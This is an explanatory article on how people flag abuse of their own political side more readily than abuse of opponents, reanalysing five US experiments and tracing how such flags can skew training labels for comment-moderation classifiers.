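# Ingroup bias in the flagging of abusive online comments, and what it means for training moderation classifiers

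## What is a flag, and how does it become a training label?

Most social media platforms and news sites let readers flag, or report, a comment they think breaks the rules. Flags help a platform find abuse that its staff and software have missed, and the decisions that follow a flag can later serve as training data for programs that moderate comments automatically. But people flag the same abuse more often when it targets their own political side. If that bias passes into the training data, a moderation program may protect some groups better than others.

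Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five experiments on this bias with participants in the United States. They define online abuse as content that contains threats, incitement to violence, dehumanising slurs or derogatory attacks. Hate is abuse that targets a protected identity such as ethnicity, religion or gender, so an attack on a party's voters is usually abuse but not hate. Criticism is a negative but non-abusive remark about a group, and readers should not flag it. The researchers prepared 24 abusive and 24 critical comments for their experiment on party politics, and changed only the party's name between versions. One abusive comment calls the party "truly vermin in human form", while a critical one complains that its members "focus on the wrong issues". Some comments are harder to classify. One that calls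 a party's voters "not very intelligent" is classed as criticism, though many readers would take it as an insult.

### One comment from posting to removal

Suppose a news site runs an article about a US election, and someone posts this invented comment below it: "Democrat voters are parasites and someone should run them out of town." The comment's target, the group it attacks, is Democrats. This group is the ingroup (the reader's own side) for a reader who votes Democrat, and the outgroup (the opposing side) for a Republican reader. Whether either reader presses the flag button depends on their threshold, which is how bad a comment must seem before they flag it. A comment that said only that Democrat voters never read past the headline would be criticism, and removing it would take down ordinary argument.

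Suppose the Democrat flags the comment. The site puts it in a queue, where a moderator checks it against the rules, decides that it dehumanises and threatens people, and takes it down. The site's database now stores the text with the verdict "abusive", which serves as a label. With many thousands of labelled comments, engineers can train a classifier, a program that predicts from the text whether a comment breaks a rule. During training, the program makes a prediction for each comment, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The next time somebody calls people parasites for how they vote, the classifier gives the comment a high score, and the site can hide it before any reader flags it.

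Suppose one word of the comment is changed so that it calls Republican voters parasites, and fewer of its readers mind it enough to flag it. The comment stays up and no moderator sees it. If the engineers treat every comment that is still up as acceptable, the database records this one as "not abusive", and two equally abusive comments have opposite labels. When this happens more often for one target than for another, the dataset has a label skew.

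### How human judgement reaches a classifier

Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 public training datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, and observed that nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on a training dataset. General-purpose language models have since reduced that dependence a little, but the source of the labels still determines how a flagger's biases could enter a system.

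The most direct method is to use the flag itself as the label. *TrollSpot* (Li, Gharibshah and colleagues, 2018) did this to detect malicious users on Disqus, a service that runs comment sections for many websites. Disqus made available the number of times readers had reported each comment. Readers had reported 66,400 of the nearly 7 million comments posted on four news sources between November 2015 and July 2016, a little under 1%. Because a single report can be an accident, the researchers set a threshold of three reports per comment. They then labelled users as malicious or benign according to how many of their comments had passed that threshold, without using moderators' decisions. Requiring several reports works well against accidental flags, which are random, but does much less about a bias that many readers of the same site share, because that bias can produce all three reports.

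Whether a raw flag is good evidence of abuse seems to depend on the site. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that flagged content very likely broke the rules on Yahoo Answers, a site where users put questions to each other. It also found a correlation of 0.90 between the number of flags users received on their questions and the number that proved valid. The correlation is weaker evidence that flags are reliable than it looks, because it would be perfect even if exactly half of each user's flags were valid.

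On YouTube, by contrast, most flagged videos stayed up. According to the *Online Nation 2022 report* (2022) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, users flagged 17.9 million different videos in the third quarter of 2021, and YouTube removed 6.2 million videos in total. Even if users had flagged every removed video, about two-thirds of the flagged ones would have survived the quarter. An engineer who used those flags directly as labels would have trained a classifier to predict what people dislike, which often differs from what YouTube removes.

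In a more careful arrangement, a moderator reviews a flag before it becomes a label. *Graph-based Features for Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (2017) describes a dataset of 4,029,343 messages exchanged by players of an online game. The abusive examples were the 779 messages that at least one player had flagged and moderators had confirmed as abusive. The researchers drew 2,000 acceptable examples at random from the messages that moderators had not confirmed as abusive.

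Moderators who see only flagged messages can reject a bad flag, but they never see abuse that nobody flagged. Those messages stay in the pool from which the acceptable examples are drawn. In the game, this probably did little damage, because confirmed abuse was only about one message in 5,000 and a random sample of 2,000 would include few abusive messages that players had missed. On a site with more abuse and more selective flaggers, the damage could be considerable, however fair the moderators are.

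Reddit is a documented case of a large platform using moderation decisions as training data. Android Authority's *Reddit will now use an AI model to fight harassment (APK teardown)* (2024) reproduced text from Reddit's Android app about its harassment filter. According to this text, the filter is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and Reddit trained it on moderators' actions and on content that its "enforcement teams have found to be violating". The labels therefore come from people who apply rules, which is better than using raw flags. But the text doesn't explain how those people came across the content, so we can't tell how much of the training material began with a user's report.

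A moderator's decision can also become a label without any flag. At the German newspaper *Rheinische Post*, a community manager reviews every comment before it appears. Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (2021) published 85,000 of these comments, with the newspaper's decisions, in *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*. They included all 7,141 blocked comments that were short enough for their study, and the rest are a random sample of accepted comments. Because staff read every comment, none is labeled acceptable merely because readers let it pass, and any leanings in the labels come from the moderators.

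The same 85,000 comments also went to paid raters, people a company hires to label comments for a dataset. This is the usual source of labels in public research data. Five raters judged each comment, after a briefing and a screening test in which they had to get 15 of 20 known cases right. A comment counted as rejected if at least three of the five would have refused to publish it. At least one rater objected to 28,833 of the comments, about four times as many as the newspaper's staff had blocked, but all five objected to only 419. Assenmacher and colleagues put the agreement at 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With agreement that low, which comments are labelled abusive depends heavily on how many votes a dataset's makers require. Unlike people who flag comments, paid raters must judge whatever they are given, but they belong to political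 sides too.

Operators can use general-purpose language models to moderate comments without any training labels from the platform. The operator writes a rule and asks the model whether a given comment breaks it. Human judgement still enters when the operator checks how well the model applies the rule, by counting how often its answers match people's labels on a test set of comments. If agreement is poor, the operator rewords the rule or switches to another model, which moves the system towards the labellers' judgements.

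*Watch Your Language* compared GPT-4, Gemini Pro and other language models of that now superseded generation with the toxicity classifiers then in wide use. The language models did significantly better, although larger ones were little better than smaller ones. Any such ranking depends on reference labels, and skewed labels would favour a model with the same skew. Researchers made this comparison, so it does not show how platforms build their own test sets.

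Outsiders can inspect little of what happens inside the large companies. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an earlier review that found platforms typically withhold moderated content for reasons of privacy, ethics and public relations. Quint et al. (2026), who surveyed people in Germany about reporting illegal content, write that platforms do not systematically disclose data on reporting behaviour, even though they often use reports to improve the training of their algorithms. Enock and colleagues likewise note that platforms do not usually reveal how much their users flag. YouTube's counts are a partial exception. Ofcom reproduces them by category, such as spam, sexual content, and hateful or abusive content, but these categories do not show whether users flagged attacks on one party's supporters more readily than attacks on the other's.

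### How often people flag

Without platform data, estimates of how many people report content have to come from surveys. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,067 UK adults in January 2023 for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*. About 86% knew that they could report content, and around 60% of those had done so at least once, or roughly half of the whole sample. Quint et al. cite a German survey in which 34% of the general population had reported something to a platform.

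The share of people who flag any particular piece of harmful content is much smaller than the share who have ever flagged something. Enock and colleagues put it at 20%, citing Ofcom and dating the figure to 2023. Ofcom actually collected the data in October and November 2021, from 3,843 internet users aged 13 and over who had recently met something potentially harmful online. "Potentially harmful" included scams, the most common item on the list, and the 20% includes people who marked something as junk. The figure is a fair indication that most people scroll on without flagging, but it doesn't measure the share of abusive comments that people flag.

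Younger people appear to flag less. In Ofcom's *Just one in six young people flag harmful content online* (2022), 17% of users aged 13 to 24 said they report potentially harmful content when they see it. The most recent figure, in Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025), is 11% among those aged 11 to 17 who had come across harmful content in the previous four weeks. The age bands differ, so the two figures do not establish a decline. Users see plenty of content they could flag. Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 4,443 UK adults, found that 77% of internet users had seen hateful content within a year and 58% had seen it weekly.

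Some of the reluctance to flag comes from disappointment with the results. Only 18% of people who had reported content told Bright and colleagues that they were always satisfied with the outcome, compared with more than 60% for blocking another user, which doesn't require a decision from the platform. In Ofcom's 2021 survey, half of those who had reported something said that nothing happened afterwards. Among people who had taken no action, 22% thought it would make no difference, 26% said the content did not affect them directly, and 19% disliked it but did not think it bad enough to meet their threshold for acting.

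Flagged comments are therefore a small selection of the abuse that people see, and the people who flag them are not a cross-section of the public. If both political sides flagged equally often, their opposite biases might partly cancel out, but the evidence on which side flags more is contradictory. In the UK survey, the odds of having reported content rose by 22% with each standard deviation towards the right of the political scale. Quint et al. found that 699 people who had used REspect!, a German service that takes reports of possibly illegal content and is separate from the platforms, leaned markedly to the left. People who seek out such a service are a particular group, so the British result may be the better guide to ordinary flagging, at least in Britain.

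### How far platforms rely on flags in 2026

In the second half of 2021, user flags led to a small share of removals on the largest platforms. According to Ofcom, user reports led to 4% of removals on Facebook, just under 4% on YouTube and about 5% on TikTok in the third quarter. Instagram's share was 6.6% in the fourth quarter. The companies' own detection systems found almost everything else. But these shares cover all kinds of content, and nudity and child safety made up much of the total. Flags could matter far more for political abuse, where a program has to tell an attack from an argument.

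Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. It would also begin to rely more on "someone reporting an issue" before acting on less severe violations (Quint et al.). Insults against a party's supporters presumably fall in that class, so a flag becomes close to a precondition for removing them, and an attack that readers choose to overlook is more likely to stay up. Meta later reported acting against 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025 (Enock and colleagues). That total alone doesn't show how many of the cases began with a report, and the shares from 2021 are too old to use instead.

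Regulation also gives platforms a reason to keep the reporting button. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives priority to reports from recognised organisations, known as trusted flaggers. REspect! was the first in Germany. In the UK, Ofcom's rules for protecting children have required better reporting tools since July 2025.

Automated moderation is meanwhile moving towards language models. Perspective, the Google tool that scores comments for toxicity and that researchers long treated as a standard measure, is still running in early December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep the service active until 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

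Some small sites are already replacing it. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users ask whether they can switch to general language models, as they had for spam filtering, and are told they can. One user complains that an older Gemini model was no longer good enough for their community and is advised to try a newer version. A single thread is weak evidence about the industry, and a platform that adopts a language model can still train it on its moderators' past decisions, as Reddit does with its filter.

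## Do people flag abuse of their own side more often?

People do flag abuse of their own side more often, at least in experiments. In all five experiments by Enock and colleagues, participants flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side than of matching abuse aimed at the opposing side, by about 4 to 12 percentage points. They still flagged roughly half of the abuse aimed at their opponents.

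### How the experiments worked

For each experiment, the researchers recruited 340 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which left 310 to 320 people per experiment and 1,581 in all. About half of each sample took one side of a dispute and half took the other. The disputes were about party politics, vaccination, human-made climate change and abortion (two experiments).

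Participants first read a short news excerpt. In the party experiment, the excerpt was about the candidates for the 2024 presidential election, and the researchers chose it to be as neutral as possible. Participants then read what looked like the comments below the story. The 24 abusive and 24 critical comments appeared in random order, mixed with five neutral ones such as "I am optimistic about what the future holds". Each comment had a flag icon below it that lit up when clicked. Most people finished the task in about seven minutes.

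The researchers adapted the abusive comments from a dataset of real online abuse. The comments range from calls to hang a party's supporters to the statement that its voters are a disgrace to the human race. The researchers asked participants to flag any comment that they found offensive and would typically want to flag in daily life. This instruction concerns personal reactions more than rules, although the researchers also reminded participants that platforms let people report posts that violate community standards.

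In four of the experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side. About half of the Democrats read 48 comments about Democrats, and the rest read the same 48 about Republicans. The researchers divided the Republicans in the same way. In the second abortion experiment, everybody saw attacks on both sides.

Swapping the target of a comment while keeping the wording separates bias from content, which is hard to do with real comments. If readers of a news site flagged more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans, the attacks on Democrats might have been nastier. In the experiment, the insult is the same whether a Republican reads that Republicans are vermin or that Democrats are.

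The same words can still be more abusive towards one target than another. For example, two of the abusive comments in the published list contain the word "lefties", which makes little sense as an insult to Republicans. The balanced samples deal with this problem. If abuse of Republicans sounded worse to everybody, it would raise the flag rate for ingroup abuse among Republican participants and for outgroup abuse among Democratic participants by the same amount. Over the whole sample these effects cancel out, leaving the difference between attacks on one's own side and attacks on the other. They don't cancel out in the results for a single party.

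### How large the gap was

The flag rates below are the share of abusive comments that participants flagged, on average.

| Experiment | Participants | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 316 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 6.7 |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 7.9 |
| Abortion, one target per person | 319 | 65.4% | 53.7% | 11.7 |
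| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 310 | 60.4% | 56.6% | 3.8 |

In the party experiment, a typical participant flagged about 12 of the 24 abusive comments when they attacked the participant's own party, and between 10 and 11 when they attacked the other. In the first abortion experiment, the difference was nearly three comments. Whether a comment was abusive mattered far more than whom it attacked, since participants flagged less than 5% of the critical comments overall.

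Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If there were no bias, a difference at least as large as the one in the party experiment would turn up about once in 90 tries, and the vaccination result about once in 50. For the other three experiments the probability was one in a thousand or less. (These tests take abuse and criticism together.)

The individual experiments are a little weaker than the term "well-powered" in the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers chose a sample size that would give them a 95% chance of detecting a bias that accounted for 4% of the variation in flagging, after setting aside the other factors. The bias accounted for 2.1% in the party experiment, 1.7% in the vaccination experiment and 3.3% in the climate experiment. Samples of this size would miss effects that small more than the planned 5% of the time. The consistency of the results is more persuasive,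 since five separate groups of people all showed a bias in the same direction.

The gap was largest in the first abortion experiment, where the targets were women who supported or opposed abortion rights. The researchers also rewrote some of the abuse to resemble online misogyny, with threats of sexual assault and comparisons to animals. Participants flagged more of this abuse overall, about 60%. Because the topic and the wording both changed, either could have widened the gap.

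The sides were also less clear-cut outside party politics. In the climate experiment, the comments attacked either people who do not believe in climate change or climate activists. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet without identifying with activists. Activists were hardly an ingroup for such participants, so the experiment may have underestimated ingroup bias. Similarly, about half of the participants in the abortion experiments were men, who shared the attacked women's opinion but not their sex.

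### What "between 17% and 63% more likely" means

In their abstract, Enock and colleagues say participants were "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of the ingroup. These percentages come from odds ratios of 1.17 to 1.63, not ratios of flag rates. Read as ratios of flag rates, they would mean 117 to 163 flags on abuse of one's own side for every 100 on the same amount of abuse of the other side, which is a larger difference than the table shows.

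The 63% figure comes from the first abortion experiment, in which participants flagged 65.4% of abusive comments about their own side and 53.7% of those about the other side. The odds of a flag are the share of comments flagged divided by the share not flagged. They were 1.89 (65.4 / 34.6) for abuse of participants' own side and 1.16 (53.7 / 46.3) for abuse of the other side, an odds ratio of 1.63, so the odds were 63% higher. But participants were only 22% more likely, in the ordinary sense, to flag abuse of their own side (65.4 / 53.7 = 1.22).

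The same calculation for every experiment brings the range down to between 7% and 22%.

| Experiment | Increase in the odds of a flag | Increase in the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 31% | 15% |
| Vaccination | 27% | 12% |
| Climate change | 37% | 16% |
| Abortion, one target per person | 63% | 22% |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 17% | 7% |

Odds ratios exaggerate in this way whenever the event is common. If *p* is the flag rate for abuse of the other side and *R* is the odds ratio, the ratio of flag rates is *R* / (1 − *p* + *pR*). The two ratios are nearly equal when *p* is close to zero but far apart when *p* is about a half, as it was here. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives 10% as a rough limit below which an odds ratio approximates the ratio of rates well. It also describes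 a newspaper that misread an odds ratio of 0.6. The newspaper reported that Black people and women with chest pain were 40% less likely than white people or men to be referred for a heart procedure, but the true difference in likelihood was 7%.

The flag rates are more useful for building a classifier, because they determine how many comments of each kind reach the moderators. A dataset builder who corrected directly for the 63% would overcorrect by a wide margin.

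### Which side showed the bias?

The average for the party experiment combines two very different results. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, a gap of 13.1 points. Democrats flagged 46.1% of the abuse aimed at Democrats and 45.6% of the abuse aimed at Republicans, a gap of only 0.5 points. Enock and colleagues conclude that only Republicans showed the bias.

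That is a fair description of what the two groups did, but the design allows another explanation. Within one party, comparing abuse of the ingroup with abuse of the outgroup also means comparing abuse of Republicans with abuse of Democrats. Suppose both parties had the same ingroup bias of 6.8 points, and everybody saw abuse of Republicans as worse, which added 6.3 points to the difference between the two targets. Among Republicans the two effects would add up to a gap of 13.1 points, while among Democrats the second would be subtracted from the first, leaving 0.5. These are the gaps the researchers found, so we cannot tell from the flag rates which explanation is right.

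The alternative is worth taking seriously, partly because the researchers say they cannot rule out that their news excerpts favoured one group or that events at the time affected one group more than the other. The result for Democrats is also imprecise. Judging by the reported p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each gap, the margin of error for either party is about plus or minus eight points, so Democrats could have a bias as large as the average for the whole sample. Interpreting this result therefore depends partly on whether other studies find the same difference between the parties.

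Either way, the two parties' biases did not cancel out. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans flagged as these participants did, they would flag about 50% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 44% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Labels from a site with a politically balanced readership could therefore still miss more of the abuse aimed at Democrats.

The contrast was less sharp in the other disputes. People who believed in human-made climate change flagged more abuse overall than people who did not, but the researchers found no sign that the ingroup bias differed between the two groups. In the first abortion experiment, both sides flagged more abuse of their own side than of the other. For vaccination, the result depends on which statistical analysis is used.

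### Why the researchers used two analyses

For the party experiment, Enock and colleagues had planned an analysis of variance. This method averages the share of comments flagged by each person within each condition, then tests whether the averages differ by more than expected from the spread among individuals. It assumes that this spread is about the same in every condition.

Flag rates tend to violate that assumption. Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023), in *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, explain that the variance of a proportion depends on its expected value, and that its distribution is lopsided unless that value is near a half. Participants flagged so few critical comments that the share flagged by most people must have been at or near zero, whereas the share of abusive comments they flagged could vary widely. The method also ignores the fact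 that percentages can't fall below 0 or exceed 100. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average of 90% with a confidence interval that extends to 115%.

The researchers therefore added a mixed-effects logistic regression, which suits the data better. It uses each person's decision on each comment instead of one percentage per person, and it models the odds of a flag, so it can't predict a flag rate below 0% or above 100%. The "mixed effects" allow each participant a different baseline, because some people flag nearly everything and others almost nothing. But the regression doesn't account for differences between comments in the same way, so it provides better evidence about whether the result would hold for other people than about whether it would hold for other abuse.

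The analysis of variance and the regression both show an overall ingroup bias in every experiment, but they differ on who showed it in the vaccination experiment. In the analysis of variance, the bias did not depend on a participant's side. In the regression, opponents of vaccination flagged abuse of their own side more often than abuse of the other side (p = 0.05), while supporters showed no clear difference for abuse (p = 0.30) and were biased only in how they flagged criticism.

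The paper reports the analysis of variance first, for consistency with the other experiments, and the discussion section describes all participants in the vaccination experiment as showing the bias. According to a footnote, however, the regression was the primary analysis in the researchers' preregistered plan for this experiment. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing between analyses after seeing the results, so the regression should take priority here. Its evidence for a difference between the sides is not strong. The p-value was 0.036, and the researchers tested several such interactions in each of five experiments, so an occasional false positive is likely.

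The two methods can also give different results without either being wrong, because analysis of variance measures differences in percentage points and logistic regression measures them in odds. A rise from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but it roughly triples the odds. Because flags on criticism are rare, a pattern in them can be negligible in an analysis of variance but prominent in a logistic regression.

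The regression also produced larger odds ratios than the ones in the abstract. For party politics, it gave 1.9, while the raw flag rates for abuse give 1.31. The regression figures are larger because they average over abuse and criticism, and the relative bias was larger for criticism in most of the experiments. In the climate experiment, the overall odds ratio was 3.25, but the ratio for abuse alone was 1.90.

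Even 1.90 is well above the 1.37 that the raw rates give for the same abuse. The remaining difference arises because the 1.90 estimate accounts for each reader's baseline tendency to flag. Suppose half of all readers are lenient and flag 10% of the abuse aimed at the other side, while the rest are strict and flag 90%. If each reader's odds of flagging are 1.9 times as high when the target is their own side, lenient readers will flag about 17% of the abuse aimed at their own side, and strict readers about 94%. Across all readers, the flag rate rises from 50% to 56%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.27. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which an odds ratio of 10 for every individual becomes about 1.6 for the population.

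Both figures are correct. The regression describes how the target changes the odds of flagging for a given kind of reader, while the raw rates describe how flagging changes across all readers together. A moderation queue contains everyone's flags, so the smaller figures are the relevant ones for training data.

### Attacks on both sides in one feed

Many online discussions contain abuse in both directions, but the first four experiments did not reproduce this. For the second abortion experiment, the researchers split the 48 comments into two sets of 24, each half abusive and half critical. Half of the participants saw the first set aimed at women who supported abortion rights and the second at women who opposed them. For the other half, the targets were swapped. No participant read the same comment twice, but each comment appeared with both targets across the experiment.

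The gap between the shares of abuse participants flagged when it targeted their own side and when it targeted the other shrank from 11.7 points in the earlier abortion experiment to 3.8. Participants flagged less of the abuse aimed at their own side (60.4%, down from 65.4%) and more of the abuse aimed at the other (56.6%, up from 53.7%). The remaining bias in flagging abuse came mainly from supporters of abortion rights, who flagged 63.1% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 56.8% of the abuse aimed at the other. Opponents of abortion flagged 57.7% and 56.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

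Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides under attack reminded participants that abuse is a shared experience. They add that professional moderators, who see abuse of many groups every day, may be less biased than ordinary users, and they recommend testing this. The idea is plausible, but participants who saw both sides attacked in the same seven minutes may instead have guessed what the study was about and tried to look fair. Moderators would not have that reason to be even-handed unless someone was checking their decisions.

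The two experiments also had different participants, so part of the change may be chance. Still, the mixed feed gives the most direct evidence that individuals are biased, because it shows how the same people treated both targets. It also gives the smallest estimate. If real comment sections resemble the mixed feed, the bias in their flags may be closer to 4 points than to 12.

### How well the results apply to real flagging

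The clearest difference from ordinary life is how much people flagged. Participants had a visible icon below every comment, a warning that some comments might be hateful and an instruction to flag what offended them. In two trials on mock video platforms, such details changed how often people reported content. In Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), adults browsed six clips, half of them potentially harmful. When the reporting option was hidden in a menu, 2% of participants reported anything. The share was 6% with a flag on the main bar, and 22% with an added prompt for people who disliked or commented on a clip. In Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023), an interactive tutorial raised reporting from 4% to 23%.

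A flag rate of about 50% is therefore a poor guide to how much abuse people flag on a real site. The effect on the bias is less clear, because neither trial compared targets from opposing sides. If the odds ratio of 1.31 from the party experiment also held on a site where readers flagged only 1% of the abuse aimed at the other side, they would flag about 1.3% of the abuse aimed at their own. That is nearly a third more, compared with 15% more in the experiment, so the relative bias on real platforms could be larger than the experimental flag rates suggest. But nobody has shown that the odds ratio would stay the same, and people who flag only the worst comments might agree more about which those are.

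The mock feed also left out usernames, profile pictures and likes, any of which could affect a decision to flag. Quint et al. note that users on a platform can report content strategically to silence opponents. Participants had no such motive, because flagging a comment in the experiment had no consequences and would not remove it. The experiments therefore measured differences in how people react without that motive, and deliberate misuse would add to those differences.

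The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and the researchers do not claim they were. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found that opt-in survey samples were about half as accurate as panels recruited at random. This is a serious problem for estimating how much the public flags. It matters less for the gap between flagging of ingroup and outgroup abuse, because the people who saw each kind came from the same pool. The gap could still differ in another population.

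People who flag comments in real life probably differ from study participants. The users of the German reporting service that Quint et al. surveyed were older, better educated, more often male and more politically active than the general public. Enock and colleagues assigned people to sides with single screening questions and did not measure how strongly they identified with them, so a lukewarm Democrat and a party activist count equally in the results. If the bias grows with attachment to one's side, which the researchers consider plausible, the averages understate it among committed partisans, who may do much of the flagging under political news.

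The data are also from 2023, before the presidential election described in the news excerpt. Bias towards one's own side is unlikely to have disappeared since, but which party shows more of it could well depend on who holds power and who feels under attack.

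## Is the bias larger for abuse or for criticism?

In all five experiments, the bias was larger for abuse when measured in percentage points but larger for criticism when measured as a ratio. Participants flagged abuse of their own side 7% to 22% more often than abuse of the other side, but they flagged criticism of their own side about two to nine times as often as criticism of the other side.

Both biases matter, because bias on abuse leaves more of it up, while bias on criticism gets ordinary argument reported.

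### The same flags on different scales

The flag rates for criticism below come from Enock and colleagues, and the gaps and ratios are calculated from their figures. Each ratio is the flag rate for a participant's own side divided by the rate for the other side.

| Experiment | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side | Gap, criticism (points) | Gap, abuse (points) | Ratio, criticism | Ratio, abuse |
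|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
| Vaccination | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 1.12 |
| Climate change | 4.6% | 0.5% | 4.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 1.16 |
| Abortion, one target per person | 5.0% | 0.98% | 4.0 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 1.22 |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.07 |

In the party experiment, the bias produced 15 extra flags for every 1,000 critical comments that people read, and 67 for every 1,000 abusive ones. But people flagged only 5 in 1,000 critical comments about the other party, so the 15 extra flags quadrupled the rate.

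Ratios of flag rates are awkward for this comparison because they have a ceiling. Participants flagged 43.8% of the abuse aimed at the other party. Even if they had flagged all the abuse aimed at their own party, the ratio would have been 2.3, well below the 4.0 for criticism.

The result also changes if we compare the shares of comments that participants left unflagged. By that measure, the bias is larger for abuse. Participants left 56.2% of abuse aimed at the other party unflagged, compared with 49.5% of abuse aimed at their own, a ratio of 1.14. For criticism, the shares were 99.5% and 98.0%, a ratio of 1.02.

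Odds ratios avoid both problems because they have no ceiling and their size is the same whether we count flags or missing flags. Calculated from the raw rates, the odds ratios for criticism are 4.1, 7.2, 9.6, 5.3 and 1.8, in the order of the table, and those for abuse are between 1.2 and 1.6. By this measure, the bias is larger for criticism in every experiment. Percentage points are still better for estimating how much abuse stays up, because they convert directly into numbers of comments.

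### What the statistical tests found

The results of the formal tests also differ because the tests measure the bias on different scales. In the first abortion experiment, the analysis of variance, which works in percentage points, showed a stronger bias for abuse (p = 0.010). In the climate experiment, the regression, which works in odds, showed a stronger bias for criticism (p = 0.003), with odds ratios of 5.56 for criticism and 1.90 for abuse.

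Analysis of variance showed no clear difference in bias between abuse and criticism in the climate, party and vaccination experiments, or in the second abortion experiment taken as a whole. In the climate experiment, however, the gap in percentage points was nearly twice as large for abuse. The evidence that the bias is larger for abuse in percentage points therefore consists of one clear result and four weaker ones in the same direction.

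The evidence for criticism has a different weakness, which is that few people flagged it. Enock and colleagues warn that a regression can inflate odds ratios when flags are very rare. In the climate experiment, about 160 people each read 24 critical comments about the other side. A flag rate of 0.5% means they flagged about 19 times in some 3,800 decisions, and another 19 flags would have halved the ratio.

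A few people may also account for many of the flags. In the party experiment, the bias on criticism came entirely from Republicans, who flagged 3.7% of the criticism of their own party and 0.3% of the criticism of Democrats. Democrats flagged 0.3% of the criticism of their own party and 0.8% of the criticism of Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If all Republicans had been about equally likely to flag criticism of their party, a gap of 3.4 points would have been overwhelming evidence of bias. The evidence from the analysis of variance was weaker (p = 0.013), which suggests that a minority did much of the flagging. Just three people who flagged all 24 critical comments could have produced the whole 3.7%. The regression, which allows for differences in how readily people flag, still showed a clear bias among Republicans (p < 0.001), but a typical Republican may not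 share it.

In the second abortion experiment, the two sides had opposite patterns. Supporters of abortion rights accounted for most of the bias on abuse but flagged criticism of the two sides at similar rates (2.1% and 1.6%). Opponents showed little bias on abuse (1.3 points), but they flagged 6.9% of the criticism of their own side and 3.4% of the criticism of the other. The difference between the two groups appeared with both statistical methods.

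Enock and colleagues conclude that supporters were biased only on abuse and opponents only on criticism. The conclusion about supporters is too strong. Supporters' odds ratio was about 1.3 for both abuse and criticism, but they flagged so little criticism that their apparent bias on it could be due to chance. Opponents' bias was larger for criticism than for abuse whether measured in percentage points, as a ratio or in odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain their result.

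This doesn't seem to be a general difference between left and right. In the vaccination experiment, it was supporters of vaccination who showed a clear bias in flagging criticism in the regression, and Enock and colleagues found no consistent political pattern across the disputes.

### Do people lower their threshold or misjudge the comments?

People may flag more comments about their own side because they notice abuse better when it concerns them, or because they need less provocation to flag a comment. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, can separate these two explanations.

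The theory assumes that every comment strikes the reader as bad to some degree. Critical comments vary around a low average and abusive comments around a higher one, forming two overlapping bell curves. The reader flags everything above their threshold. Sensitivity, the distance between the two averages, measures how well the reader tells abuse from criticism.

A reader with a lower threshold flags more abuse and more criticism, while a reader with greater sensitivity can flag more abuse without flagging more criticism.

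Let *H* be the share of abusive comments that people flag and *F* the share of critical comments. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(2%) is about −2.05. Then:

- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Both are in standard deviations. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive value means people are reluctant to flag.

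For comments about participants' own party, *z*(50.5%) is 0.013 and *z*(2.0%) is −2.054. The sensitivity is therefore 0.013 + 2.054 = 2.07, and the threshold is (2.054 − 0.013) / 2 = 1.02. The same calculation for comments about the other party gives the second row of this table.

| Target | Abuse flagged | Criticism flagged | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party | 50.5% | 2.0% | 2.07 | 1.02 |
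| Other party | 43.8% | 0.5% | 2.42 | 1.37 |

Participants were no better at telling abuse from criticism when comments targeted their own party, and if anything they were worse. They flagged more of both, as they would with a lower threshold for flagging. Enock and colleagues write that the bias "subtly shifts sensitivity to reporting abuse", but they use "sensitivity" in its everyday sense. In signal detection theory, this shift is closer to a change in threshold.

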